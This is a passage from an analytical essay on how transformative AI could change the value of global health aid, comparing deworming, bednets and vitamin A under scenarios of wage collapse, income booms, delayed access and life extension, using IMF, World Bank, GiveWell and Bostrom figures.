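- **Exposure**, the share of work that AI can affect. Up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, against 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or do manual work.
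- **Preparedness**, an index covering digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 and the low-income group 0.38.
- **Access** to chips, data and models, which they assumed to be unrestricted in the main scenario.

They then ran these boosts through a model of the world economy. With fast productivity growth, output after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States and 2.7% higher in low-income countries than it would have been without AI. With slow productivity growth, the figures are 1.8% and 0.9%. If export controls or similar restrictions halve the productivity gains in poor and emerging economies (China excepted), the effect in the United States is more than three times the effect in low-income countries. Raising each poor country's preparedness to the level of the best in its group narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

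A rise of 2.7% would barely affect the value of aid, since at η = 1 it would reduce the value of an extra dollar by less than three cents. UNDP is more optimistic and thinks AI could eventually add about two percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific. Over ten years, that would make people 22% richer and reduce the value of an extra dollar by 18 cents, which would still leave most of its value.

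None of these figures is a forecast for transformative AI. Even the IMF model's optimistic case has AI raising American productivity by only 4.3% over the decade, far short of another industrial revolution. The model also leaves out unemployment and how the gains are distributed within each country. Still, it gives a reason to expect poor countries to gain proportionally less, and other research agrees. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a Bank for International Settlements study of 56 economies and 16 industries, concludes that many emerging economies gain less because they specialise in work that AI affects little and are less ready to adopt it. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, similarly points to their lack of knowledge-intensive services.

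### Trade, migration and transfers

If AI makes rich countries richer, they may buy more of what poor countries sell, such as coffee, holidays and copper. Poor countries would benefit this way only if AI doesn't also let rich countries do without some of those imports, which is the main worry about trade.

Or the farmer may have a son on a building site in Johannesburg who sends money home. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens 2025), a presentation of the UNDP report, says that AI will reshape office and communication jobs most and leave manual work largely unaffected. If so, remittances from builders, carers and farm workers could stay steady at first, and might even grow as their employers get richer. They would be at risk once robots can do the same work, or if voters who have lost office jobs turn against immigration.

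The remaining route is for somebody to give the farmer money. The world could easily afford this. Paying $2 a day to 800 million people, roughly the number in extreme poverty, would cost about $580 billion a year, or half a percent of world output. After ten years of 20% annual growth, the same payments would cost less than a tenth of a percent of output.

Nobody would be required to share the gains from AI with people in poor countries. When technology helps some people and hurts others in the same country, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) points out that no system exists for doing this between countries, and that governments mainly look after their own citizens. The United States, for example, recently cut its support for HIV treatment while its own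 economy was growing. Private donors might be more generous, and even a few very rich ones could make a big difference, but relying on them is risky because the outcome would depend on the decisions of a small number of people.

### How AI could make poor countries poorer

Most poor countries sell the rest of the world raw materials, the products of cheap labour, or both. Korinek and Stiglitz ask what happens if AI lets other countries get by with less of each. In their simplest model of labour,

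Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

AI lets machines take over tasks from workers, which raises α, the share of income that goes to capital. Firms adopt AI only if it raises output, so the world as a whole gets richer. But workers get a smaller share of income, and their total income falls if K ÷ L is less than e^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), where K is capital (including skills) and L is unskilled labour.

Suppose K is 2, L is 1 and AI raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises 7%, but labour's income falls 11%. A country with only labour to sell becomes 11% poorer, although it is just as productive as before.

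Workers may not stay poorer. AI makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and that raises wages. In the example, if they keep building until the return on capital falls to its original level, workers end up about 20% better off than before AI. This could take decades. Korinek and Stiglitz show that it may not happen at all if production also needs something people can't make more of, such as land. Landowners could then collect all the gains and more.

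The same reasoning applies to exporters of raw materials. If AI helps the world use less oil, oil exporters lose income. But demand for the minerals in chips and batteries is rising, which should help countries that have them. Rethink Priorities doubts that the citizens of those countries will see much of the money. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, rare earth mining boomed to supply Chinese industry, and the revenue helped finance the military regime.

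AI could also hurt poor countries by drawing investment away from them, according to *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024). The Stanford simulation divides the world into 17 regions and speeds up automation so that labour's share of American income falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would. By 2050, this makes the American economy 71% larger but leaves world output almost unchanged.

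The reason is that the new technology needs a lot of capital. American firms adopt it immediately because their workers are expensive. Firms in poor regions keep using people because wages there are low and borrowing is expensive. Meanwhile, American investment pushes up interest rates everywhere, and savers move their money to where returns are higher. In the model, even China doesn't adopt the technology until 2046. When Benzell and Ye tried more extreme versions, with 90% or more of income going to capital, governments in sub-Saharan Africa ran short of money for the welfare payments they had planned. In the longer run, growth was so fast that governments had more revenue than the model could allocate to spending.

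I would not read too much into the exact numbers, which depend on AI being expensive to adopt.

A poor country needs little capital to use AI that runs on a cheap phone, but a lot to build an automated factory. The IMF's July 2026 outlook shows a similar gap between countries that are part of the technology boom and those that mostly aren't. According to Nukta, the IMF expected weaker activity in energy-importing countries with little part in the boom, many of them poor, though energy costs are also a reason.

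### The lost rung

The World Bank's most reassuring findings are about jobs, and they suggest that developing countries could get nearly the same benefit from generative AI as rich ones, with about a third of the risk. Its researchers estimate that the technology puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. It could make workers much more productive in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in rich ones.

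But the estimate counts jobs that people have now. Although the farmer has no call-centre job to lose, AI might prevent the farmer's daughter from getting a factory job in 2040. Countries such as South Korea got rich by moving workers from farms into export factories, which could compete at first because wages were low. If robots make it cheap to produce shirts in Ohio, companies have less reason to open a factory in Malawi, and may bring home some of the work they now do abroad.

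Rethink Priorities stresses that factories in poor countries have tended to catch up with the world's best even where government is bad, which is much less true of farms and most services. So if AI closed off manufacturing, the countries with the weakest institutions would lose the route to growth that suited them best. AI is also good at call-centre work, data entry and basic programming, which had looked like an alternative. Schellekens names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where workers could be displaced before the government can afford to retrain them.

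Manufacturing was already becoming a narrower route out of poverty between 1990 and 2018, when much of the catching up with rich countries took place in a few modern firms that employed a small part of the workforce. Some of the countries that don't industrialise after transformative AI arrives wouldn't have done so without it either.

### What holds poor countries back

Rethink Priorities sorts these effects using three traditions in development economics, each with its own explanation of why some countries stay poor.

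In the geographic tradition, countries are poor because of disease, heat, poor soil and distance from the sea. AI looks most useful here, since it could produce new medicines, hardier crops and better forecasts. In the institutional tradition, countries are poor because their governments serve a small elite. AI could help an honest tax office catch fraud, but it could also help a dictator watch everyone cheaply. Rulers who need productive workers have a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. That is one of the pressures that have made governments improve, and AI might weaken it by reducing the need for workers. In the third tradition, countries escape poverty through export industry, which AI threatens directly.

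Rethink Priorities concludes that AI may do the most to ease the constraints that matter least to long-run growth. This conclusion depends on institutions and trade mattering more than geography, and some of the evidence it cites for institutions is weak. For example, Conley and Kelly found that the link between colonial forced labour and poverty in Peru could easily be due to chance. The analysis also leaves out superintelligence, which might build roads and power stations as readily as it designs drugs. Even then, a government that didn't want its people to have these things could probably block them.

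### How long earlier technologies took

According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40 and the internet took 20. ChatGPT spread much faster, and middle-income countries produced half of its traffic within six months.

These figures measure when a technology arrives, which can be long before most people have it. ChatGPT, for example, can be available in a country on the day of its release and change very few people's work there. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa still lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Schellekens uses work by the economists Comin and Mestieri, who found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how much people use them has grown.

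Medicines can also be slow to reach poor countries. Effective combination treatment for HIV came into use in rich countries in 1996, but the big international programmes that paid for it in Africa, the Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR, started only in 2002 and 2003. The drugs already existed, but patients were waiting for money and clinics.

People disagree about how fast the industrial revolution helped the poor. In a forum discussion, *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people working on global health*, one participant argued that fast AI growth should make people less keen on deworming, and said they would be surprised if the industrial revolution hadn't done more against poverty in developing countries than any health programme. Another agreed that the industrial revolution very likely had, but said that it had taken a long time and that new technology has often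 been slow to help people far from where it was invented.

They could both be right. Income per person in the tropics fell from about 70% of the temperate level in 1820 to 25% in 1992, according to figures that Rethink Priorities cites. If temperate incomes rose tenfold over that period, tropical incomes rose about 3.6-fold, which is a huge gain but only 0.7% a year. GiveWell's discount rate already includes 1.7% a year for rising incomes, so an AI revolution that reached the poor as slowly as the industrial one would give GiveWell no reason to raise that part of its rate.

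### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

In June 2026 Coefficient Giving asked for proposals on how global health work should prepare for transformative AI. In *RFP: Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, Mousa (2026) describes several possible futures that would call for different work, without predicting which will happen.

One possible future is a "compressed 21st century" in medicine, in which AI produces decades of discoveries within a few years. The hard part would then be approving the treatments and getting them to poor people. Alternatively, AI might speed up only some stages, such as designing molecules, and leave clinical trials and manufacturing nearly as slow as before. In another future, poor countries lose a path to development as factories move back to rich countries, foreign investment dwindles and AI does the remote work that poor countries used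 to sell. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would have large young populations without enough jobs, and governments would collect less tax to pay for health care.

These futures can happen together. The farmer's family could get a cure for malaria in the same decade that the local clinic loses its funding.

The call offered grants of up to $10 million, with larger ones possible. Its examples included a quarterly tracker of outsourcing jobs in exposed countries, an organisation working on access to drugs that AI discovers, and early planning for an institution like the Global Fund to bring AI's benefits to the poor. It excluded work on extinction risk and projects that simply use AI in clinics, schools or farms, because Coefficient Giving funds those elsewhere.

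Part of this preparation is building up clinical trials and drug regulators in poor countries, which Mousa notes takes a long time. AI would make that work more valuable, since a regulator that can approve only two drugs a year becomes a serious obstacle when fifty are waiting.

### A lag of 5, 15 or 30 years

The table shows how different lags would affect the benefits of three kinds of health aid. It assumes a median of ten years until transformative AI arrives, with the same chance of arrival each year, and an ordinary discount rate of 2.6%. It also assumes that each programme delivers its full benefit until AI's gains reach the people it serves, and nothing afterwards. The years of benefit are invented.

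| Programme | Years of benefit | No lag | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1–3 | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training nurses | 4–30 | 39% | 55% | 82% | 100% |
| Research on a malaria vaccine | 12–40 | 22% | 31% | 59% | 92% |

With a lag of even five years, AI is no longer a reason to invest less in bednets. With a lag of fifteen years, training nurses is nearly as good an investment as it would be without AI, and with thirty years, so is the vaccine research. The slow project from earlier, whose benefits come in years 16 to 55, would keep 20% of its value with a five-year lag, 40% with fifteen years and 75% with thirty. This matters for any childhood treatment that pays off in adult wages. The figures for nurses are probably too low, because somebody has to give patients the new medicines.

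The harm could also come well before the benefits. An investor who expects cheap robots can cancel a factory this year, but building a power line to a village takes much longer. If the villagers grew poorer in the meantime, aid would be more valuable than if AI had never arrived.

Some gains from AI will probably reach the poor sooner than others. Advice by phone and drugs that donors are eager to buy might take five years, while past experience suggests that higher incomes will take fifteen years or more. A funder who expects an AI-designed malaria vaccine to reach Malawi long before higher wages do should cut slow malaria research first and be much more reluctant to cut projects that raise incomes.

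## Child health, schooling and earnings decades later

Projects that raise incomes can take decades to do so. To judge deworming, a charity evaluator must estimate the present value of forty years of slightly higher pay, which won't begin until the treated children grow up. This *long-run income effect*, the rise in adult earnings caused by better health, nutrition or schooling in childhood, is nearly the whole case for deworming.

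### From a pill to a present value

Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explains how GiveWell does the calculation:

1. Start with the measured effect. In a Kenyan trial, extra deworming in childhood raised adult earnings and consumption by about 11%.
2. Shrink it. Judging by what deworming does for health and schooling, GiveWell would have expected a gain of about 1%. Combining that expectation with the trial gives 1.4%, or 13% of the measured effect.
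3. Assume that the child starts work eight years after treatment and works for forty years.
4. Discount the gains at 4% a year.
5. Take off 10%, because the effect may fade as people get older.
6. Take off more where worms are less common than they were in the trial. GiveWell (2017) put this reduction at roughly a factor of ten.

If the child would otherwise live on $1,000 a year as an adult (an invented figure), a gain of 1.4% is $14 a year, or $560 over a working life. Discounting cuts that to $211, and the allowance for fading cuts it to $190. In a place with a tenth of the worm burden, it would be $19. Deworming costs about 50 cents per person treated, so even $19 is several times the cost of the two or three years of treatment that produced it.

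Other child health programmes also get some of their estimated value from higher incomes later in life, though much less. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) attributes 59% of the value in Uganda to preventing deaths of children under five, 9% to preventing deaths of older people and 32% to higher adult incomes. Across countries, the income share is about 25% to 40%. For vitamin A supplementation in Guinea, it is 20%, according to GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* (2025).

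These shares depend on a moral judgement. GiveWell values preventing a young child's death as much as doubling one person's consumption for 116 years. If a donor gave all prevented deaths half as much weight, income gains would make up 48% of the value of nets in Uganda instead of 32%.

The evidence for income effects is also weaker for nets and vitamin A than for deworming. For nets, GiveWell relies on two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria and discounts their combined result by 70%, but it is still "nervous" that such a large share of the value depends on them. Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* calls the income figures suspiciously large because they imply that nets are four times as cost-effective at raising incomes as giving people money. There is no direct evidence for vitamin A, so Guyenet devised an indirect way to estimate the effect in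 *A method for estimating adult consumption effects of interventions*.

### Twenty years of follow-up in Kenya

In 1998 a charity began a program to deworm pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya. More than 90% of the children had worms, and over a third had moderate or heavy infections. The charity couldn't afford to start everywhere at once, so it went down a list of the schools and assigned every third one to the same group, making three groups. One group started in 1998, another in 1999 and the third in 2001. Pupils in the first two groups had about 2.4 more years of deworming than pupils in the third, who serve as the control group.

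The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found that absence from school fell by about a quarter in the first two years. In *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021) followed a sample of about 7,500 pupils into adulthood, interviewing them about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. They tracked people who had moved to Nairobi or left Kenya, and in the last round they reached 84% of those still alive, a high share for a study this long.

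In the 15- and 20-year interviews combined, consumption per person was 14% higher in the treated group's households. A difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Individual earnings over all three rounds were 6.5% higher, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Hourly earnings were 13% higher. Treated people were also more likely to live in a city and worked about two more hours a week outside farming.

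The gains were very uneven. Consumption rose by 46% among people who were over 12 when the programme began and fell by 8% among younger ones, though this decrease could easily be due to chance. The point estimates were also much larger for men than for women.

The pills are so cheap that a much smaller effect would justify them. Hamory and colleagues calculate that the consumption gains give a return of 37% a year, and that about $8 a year in extra income from year 10 to year 25 would be enough for a return of 10%.

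The main worry is relying so heavily on one trial. The trial began during the floods of the 1997–98 El Niño, which probably made infections unusually heavy. Two other long-term studies once seemed to support its findings, but GiveWell's *Combination Deworming* (2013, since updated) no longer relies on either. In Uganda, four more years of data made the gains in test scores statistically indistinguishable from zero. David Roodman's reanalysis found no robust evidence that the campaign against hookworm in the American South a century ago had raised incomes. Reviews of many short-term trials have found that mass deworming increases weight by about 0.1 kg, and two of the reviews found no effect on height, cognition or school performance. It is hard to see how such small changes in childhood could raise adult income by a tenth.

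SoGive's *Economic losers* calls the link between deworming and earnings a "black box". It also notes that if someone dewormed as a child gets a job that somebody else would have had, part of the gain comes at the other person's expense. After adjusting for this and making other changes, SoGive estimated that deworming was 6 to 10 times as valuable as giving cash, compared with GiveWell's estimate of 12 to 19 times at the time. This objection would be more serious if AI had made jobs scarce, because more of the gain would then come from taking jobs that others would have had.

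Evidence from younger children is limited. Owen Ozier studied children in the same Kenyan communities who were under one year old when the deworming began. They took no pills but were exposed to fewer worms as they grew up. Ten years later their cognitive scores were higher by the equivalent of 0.5 to 0.8 years of schooling, although they were no taller. A 35-year follow-up of a nutrition programme for pregnant women and young children in Guatemala found improvements in adult skills and productivity. But the programme covered only four villages, so the effect of a local change such as a new road could be mistaken for the effect of better food, and researchers traced only 63% of the participants.

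### Fixed sums and percentages

The Kenyan results also bear on what would happen if AI made wages rise quickly. Here are the earnings figures by round, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices:

| Years after treatment | Control group's yearly earnings | Extra earnings of treated group | Extra as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $330 | $87 | 26% |
| 15 | $1,165 | $83 | 7% |
| 20 | $2,133 | $85 | 4% |

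The gain in dollars hardly changed while the control group's earnings rose more than sixfold. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* pointed out that the effect seemed to be shrinking, and GiveWell responded by adding its 10% reduction. It gave the decline only half weight because the estimates are imprecise and the surveys changed. At ten years, a quarter of the sample was still at school and the researchers weren't counting farm profits, so the $330 figure is probably too low. Among studies of other childhood programmes, Cohen also found about as many with fading effects as with growing ones.

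Whether the benefit is a percentage gain or a fixed sum would matter much more after transformative AI. If wages boomed, a percentage gain would keep its value (at η = 1), while a fixed sum would become trivial. The Kenyan figures look more like a fixed sum. However, they describe people moving through their twenties and early thirties, and a wage boom could work differently.

If η is above 1, even a percentage gain in wages loses value as wages rise. GiveWell usually sets η at 1 but, according to Rethink Priorities, uses 1.59 to calculate the growth part of its discount rate. At 1.59, a tenfold rise in wages cuts the value of each later year's 1.4% gain by 74%. The reviewers recommended using one value of η throughout but didn't say which. For a child who may live through an AI boom, the choice of η could matter more than anything else in the discount rate.

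### A child treated in 2026

In GiveWell's model, a child treated in 2026 works from 2034 to 2073. The table shows how the $190 changes under different assumptions about work in the child's country. It also shows the value of three programmes as a multiple of giving the same money as cash. The starting multiples are GiveWell's: 13 for deworming in Nigeria (the middle of its range of 11 to 15), 15.5 for nets in Uganda and 11 for vitamin A in Guinea. They come from different years, so small differences between them mean little.

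| What happens to work | Value of the $190 | Deworming | Nets | Vitamin A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $190 | 13 | 15.5 | 11 |
| Work is worthless from 2036 | $18 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Nothing changes for twenty years, then work is worthless | $90 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Wages rise tenfold in 2036 and the gain stays at 1.4% | $190 | 13 | 15.5 | 11 |
| Wages rise tenfold in 2036 and the gain stays at $14 | $35 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
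| Only physical work keeps its value from 2036 | $104 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 9.9 |

(The discount rate is 4% throughout and η is 1. The table treats all of deworming's value as income, and assumes that children who get nets or vitamin A start work in 2041. It holds the value of cash and of a saved life fixed, though AI could change both.)

Deworming starts out ahead of vitamin A, but in four of the five scenarios where something changes, now or later, it falls behind vitamin A and below 8 times cash. That was GiveWell's bar for its top charities when it made the vitamin A grant. Nets and vitamin A stay above the bar in every row, because most of their value comes from saving children who would otherwise die within a few years.

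Suppose that either work becomes worthless in 2036 or nothing changes. If the chance that work becomes worthless is 21%, deworming and vitamin A are equally good, and at 43% deworming falls below 8 times cash. Someone with a ten-year median for transformative AI, who expects it to take five more years to affect wages in Nigeria, would put the chance of some effect by 2036 at 29%. That is high enough for a funder to prefer vitamin A only if the effect is likely to be very bad for workers.

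In the twenty-year row, the first twelve years of work provide nearly half of the present value of all forty, because later earnings are discounted more. A funder who thinks AI will be slow to reach rural Africa can therefore count on about half of deworming's value, even if wages fall to zero after that.

The last row assumes, as a guess, that half of the gain comes from physical health and half from schooling and cognition. If the gain were entirely physical, the child would keep the full $190, and if it were entirely cognitive, only $18. The Kenyan results don't show what the real split is. J-PAL's *Long-run and Intergenerational Impacts of Child Health Gains from Deworming in Kenya* reports that girls made the larger gains in school, and that the share of them who passed the secondary school entrance exam rose by 10 percentage points. Most of the extra income, however, went to men, which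 suggests that strength and stamina matter. But the older pupils, who gained the most income, also stayed in school almost half a year longer. Women may also have had fewer chances to use their schooling to earn more, since they did about three times as much housework as men.

### Benefits that don't depend on wages

A person can benefit from better health or a sharper mind without doing paid work. In Kenya, people treated for worms were a little more likely to describe their health as very good ten years later. The largest benefit of this kind may be to the next generation. *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the children of treated participants were 22% less likely to die before age five, a reduction of 17 deaths per 1,000 births.

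If that result holds up, it weakens the contrast between deworming as an income programme and nets as a life-saving one. The deaths that deworming prevents are still far off, since a girl treated in 2026 might have her first child around 2040. Walker and colleagues attribute the effect to factors including better health and education, higher living standards, living in cities and later childbearing. Some of these could still matter if paid work ends. But if AI has brought good medicine to every village by 2040, far fewer children will be dying, so having dewormed their parents will prevent fewer deaths.

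Deworming doesn't seem to make people noticeably happier. *A can of worms* (Dupret, McGuire and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from the same Kenyan survey and found a small long-run effect on wellbeing that was not statistically significant. This result doesn't support a donor's hope that deworming would still improve lives after wages disappear.

Health and schooling might also become more valuable when jobs are changing quickly. People who are healthy and can read well should find it easier to learn a new trade, move to where the work is, or use an AI tool that gives farming advice. The treated Kenyans were more likely to move to cities and leave farming. It is less clear that this would help them in an AI transition, because AI can do a larger share of office work than of farm work, and workers who had left farming might be the first to lose their jobs.

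The Covid pandemic partly tested whether these gains survive disruption. Duhon, Fernald and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational Human Capital Impacts and Complementarities in Kenya*, studied 3,500 young children of people from the original trial. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, before schools closed, the older children of treated parents did better in maths and language than other children their age. This advantage didn't appear among the children most affected by the closures. So at least one benefit of healthier parents seems to have depended on schools being open. An AI transition that left schools open, or supplied good tutors by phone, might not do this damage.

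### Evaluators who leave AI out

GiveWell has been cutting its deworming grants for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, it took deworming off its list of top charities in 2022 because the effect was too uncertain, although it still saw "a small chance" of large income gains. GiveWell (2025) gives two reasons for cutting back further. In Kenya, the share of children with common intestinal worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% a decade later, so each new round of pills does less good. Deworming grants also take a lot of staff time for the small amounts of money involved. GiveWell continues to fund deworming in parts of Nigeria, where infections are still moderately common.

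GiveWell's published list of ways its estimate for malaria nets could be wrong includes malaria vaccines, resistant mosquitoes and the speculative income effect, but not AI. GiveWell's public reply to OscarD's post on AI timelines offered thanks for the entry but didn't address its argument.

Other evaluators leave AI out because they doubt that it will either kill everyone or make everyone rich. Some accept in principle that a boom would make extra income less valuable, but expect little effect on health programmes. They add that richer people get more heart disease and diabetes, so programmes that prevent those diseases could become more valuable.

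The best argument for leaving AI out of the deworming estimate is probably that the estimate is already so uncertain that a disputed forecast about Nigerian wages in 2045 might add more noise than information. GiveWell's best guess for the income effect is about an eighth of what the trial measured, and in most places it then makes another large cut because infections are lighter. But if AI halves the value of later income, it halves the value of deworming whether the true effect is 1% or 10%, while reducing the value of vitamin A by only a tenth. An evaluator could publish the income share of each programme beside its total, as GiveWell already does for nets and vitamin A, and let donors apply their own discount for AI.

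## Saving lives now when AI may lengthen them

Most of the value of malaria nets and vitamin A comes from preventing deaths, and AI could make preventing a death worth more. If AI brings medicine that gives people decades or centuries of extra healthy life, a child who dies of malaria in 2026 loses those years too, so a net that would have prevented the death is worth more than an ordinary estimate suggests.

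### Expected years for a child of three

The number of years that a donor can expect to add by saving a child is roughly

L − x × (L − T) + s × a × G

- L is the number of ordinary years the child has left.
- x is the chance that AI kills everyone, and T is the number of years until AI arrives.
- s is the chance that the child is still alive after AI arrives.
- a is the chance that a life-extending treatment exists and reaches the child.
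- G is the number of years the treatment adds.

Suppose L is 65 and T is 10 for a three-year-old in a malarial district. If the child also has a 5% chance of dying of something else in those ten years, s is 0.95 × (1 − x).

The hardest number to choose is G. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine kept everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Bostrom also tries a cautious figure of 20 extra years, in case ageing proves untreatable. The table uses both figures, along with a lifespan of 150. The values of x and a are guesses.

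| Case | x | a | G | Years lost to extinction risk | Years added by treatment | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 10% | 20 | 11 | 1.5 | 55.5 |
| Life to 150 | 10% | 25% | 82 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 77 |
| Generous | 5% | 50% | 1,335 | 3 | 602 | 665 |
| Likely doom, but very long lives otherwise | 50% | 10% | 1,335 | 27.5 | 63 | 101 |

In the cautious case, AI makes saving the child less valuable because the risk of extinction takes away more expected years than the treatment adds. In the last row, the child has a 50% chance of escaping extinction and a 10% chance of getting the treatment, but saving the child is still worth over 50% more than it would be without AI.

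The treatment adds more than 65 expected years, and so outweighs the 65 ordinary years, when s × a × G is above 65. If G is 1,335, this requires only a 5% chance that the child survives and gets the treatment (s × a). If G is 82, it requires a 79% chance, and if G is 20, even a 100% chance is too low. The result therefore depends more on how many years the treatment could eventually add than on the exact odds of access.

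### Why abundance cuts income gains but not saved lives

Abundance makes extra income less valuable, but it doesn't reduce the value of saving a life. In the 2022 comments on OscarD's post, St Jules guessed that evaluators should therefore discount a life-saving programme only for the chance of extinction or a global catastrophe. AI might also have saved the same people without the programme, but St Jules thought this unlikely for GiveWell's charities, which use donations within a couple of years.

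Using one discount for both kinds of programme can cause a large error. If the median time until AI arrives is ten years and the hazard is constant, a three-year-old can expect about 14 years before it arrives. An analyst who treats AI's arrival as the end of all benefits would credit the net with those 14 years and ignore the other 51 years of the child's expected life. If AI's arrival has only a one in ten chance of causing extinction, the right figure is about 60 years, even if AI never lengthens anyone's life.

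The invented example from earlier assumed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 50% chance that it solves the problem and a 40% chance that it changes nothing. With those odds, later income gains keep 40% of their value. If solving the problem means making everyone rich, saving a child's life keeps at least 90% of its value. If abundance also doubles the years the child has left, it keeps about 140%.

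Coey (2026) describes an argument by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones that an extra year of life, unlike an extra dollar, keeps its value as people get richer. On their model, the United States should eventually spend over 30% of its income on health care. Spending has risen only from about 16% in 2007 to 18% now, so either the model overstates how much people want longer lives or health care is a poor way to buy them.

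Suppose that AI halves the value of later income and that the "life to 150" case is right about children under five. Among GiveWell's programmes, nets in Uganda would then fall from 15.5 times the value of cash to about 14.7, while deworming in Nigeria would fall from 13 to 6.5. Slow ways of saving lives have less of this advantage. If a malaria vaccine takes until 2040 to develop, AI may by then have found another way to save the same children.

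### What AI might do for lifespan

The best-known forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He expects a "compressed 21st century", in which medicine makes fifty to a hundred years of progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He argues that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology, and that these discoveries tend to come from a few very good researchers and often could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone thought of using it to edit genes. Amodei therefore thinks millions of AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. A hundred times as fast seems too much to him, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for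 the results of others.

Amodei lists a human lifespan of 150 among the likely results. He calls this "on trend", since life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But the biologist Venki Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Will we ever achieve immortality?*, points out that maximum lifespan did not double. Michelangelo lived to almost 90, and nobody has passed 120 since Jeanne Calment died at 122 in 1997. The twentieth-century gains came from preventing early deaths, and going far beyond 120 would mean changing the biology of ageing. Amodei accepts that this needs different methods, and cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%.

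Amodei also suggests that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity". Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, explains this as the point where life expectancy rises by more than a year every year, so that each new treatment keeps people alive until the next one. Life expectancy currently rises by a couple of months a year. Several studies that Steele cites put the biological limit on human lifespan near 150, and Amodei says there is no guarantee that escape velocity is possible.

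Two years on, Amodei is at least as confident. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that in September 2026 he predicted AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, after Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. In November he told prospective investors in Anthropic that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be things of the past within ten years. The company has begun its own drug discovery and opened a laboratory in San Francisco, according to 박 (2026), in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*. A pitch to investors is weak evidence, and Amodei said in August that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive and that the way to persuade them is to cure it.

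Medicine has advanced. Steele mentions a trial in which ten of twelve people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin after receiving lab-grown cells, and a baby who is doing well on a gene therapy that doctors designed just for him. But these treatments target particular diseases, and a person cured of one disease still ages.

The nearest thing to evidence on ageing is a trial of rentosertib, a drug that Insilico found using AI. Among 42 older patients with a lung disease, those who took the drug had lower estimated biological ages afterwards, while those on placebo changed little (Medical Economics' *AI-designed drug could slow aging* (2026)). The largest reduction was six years. The estimates come from proteins in the blood, which may have looked younger only because the drug treated the lung disease. Alex Zhavoronkov, who founded Insilico, told the Wall Street Journal that proving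 an effect on ageing would take a decade, and that it is "absolute nonsense" to think AI has brought a doubled lifespan within reach. *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (Negrin Ochoa, 2026) quotes him saying that no drug has yet been shown to extend human life.

Even if drugs could reverse much of ageing, random mutations might still build up in people's DNA and limit how long they live (Fike, 2026, *Scientists May Have Found the Ultimate Limit of the Human Lifespan*). But *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that people have repeatedly outlived the limits experts proposed in the twentieth century. In the 1960s, for example, many thought death rates had little further to fall, but then deaths from heart disease dropped.

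A child of three would be 53 in 2076, though, so a treatment for ageing could take fifty years and still arrive in time. Zhavoronkov is sceptical about the next decade or so, and only a permanent biological limit would rule out the longer lives in the table. Twenty extra years seems quite likely to be possible in that time, but 1,400 is a guess about medicine that nobody has begun to demonstrate.

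### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom uses the 1,400 years to answer a different question, which is how soon people now alive should want superintelligence. They have about 40 years left on average. If x is the risk of extinction, launching superintelligence immediately raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success adds only 20 years to those 40, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

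When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. The analysis leaves out future generations, and Bostrom says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent.

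A donor can accept the 1,400 years and still reject the case for haste, because a bednet doesn't put anyone else's life at risk.

### How much is a very long life worth?

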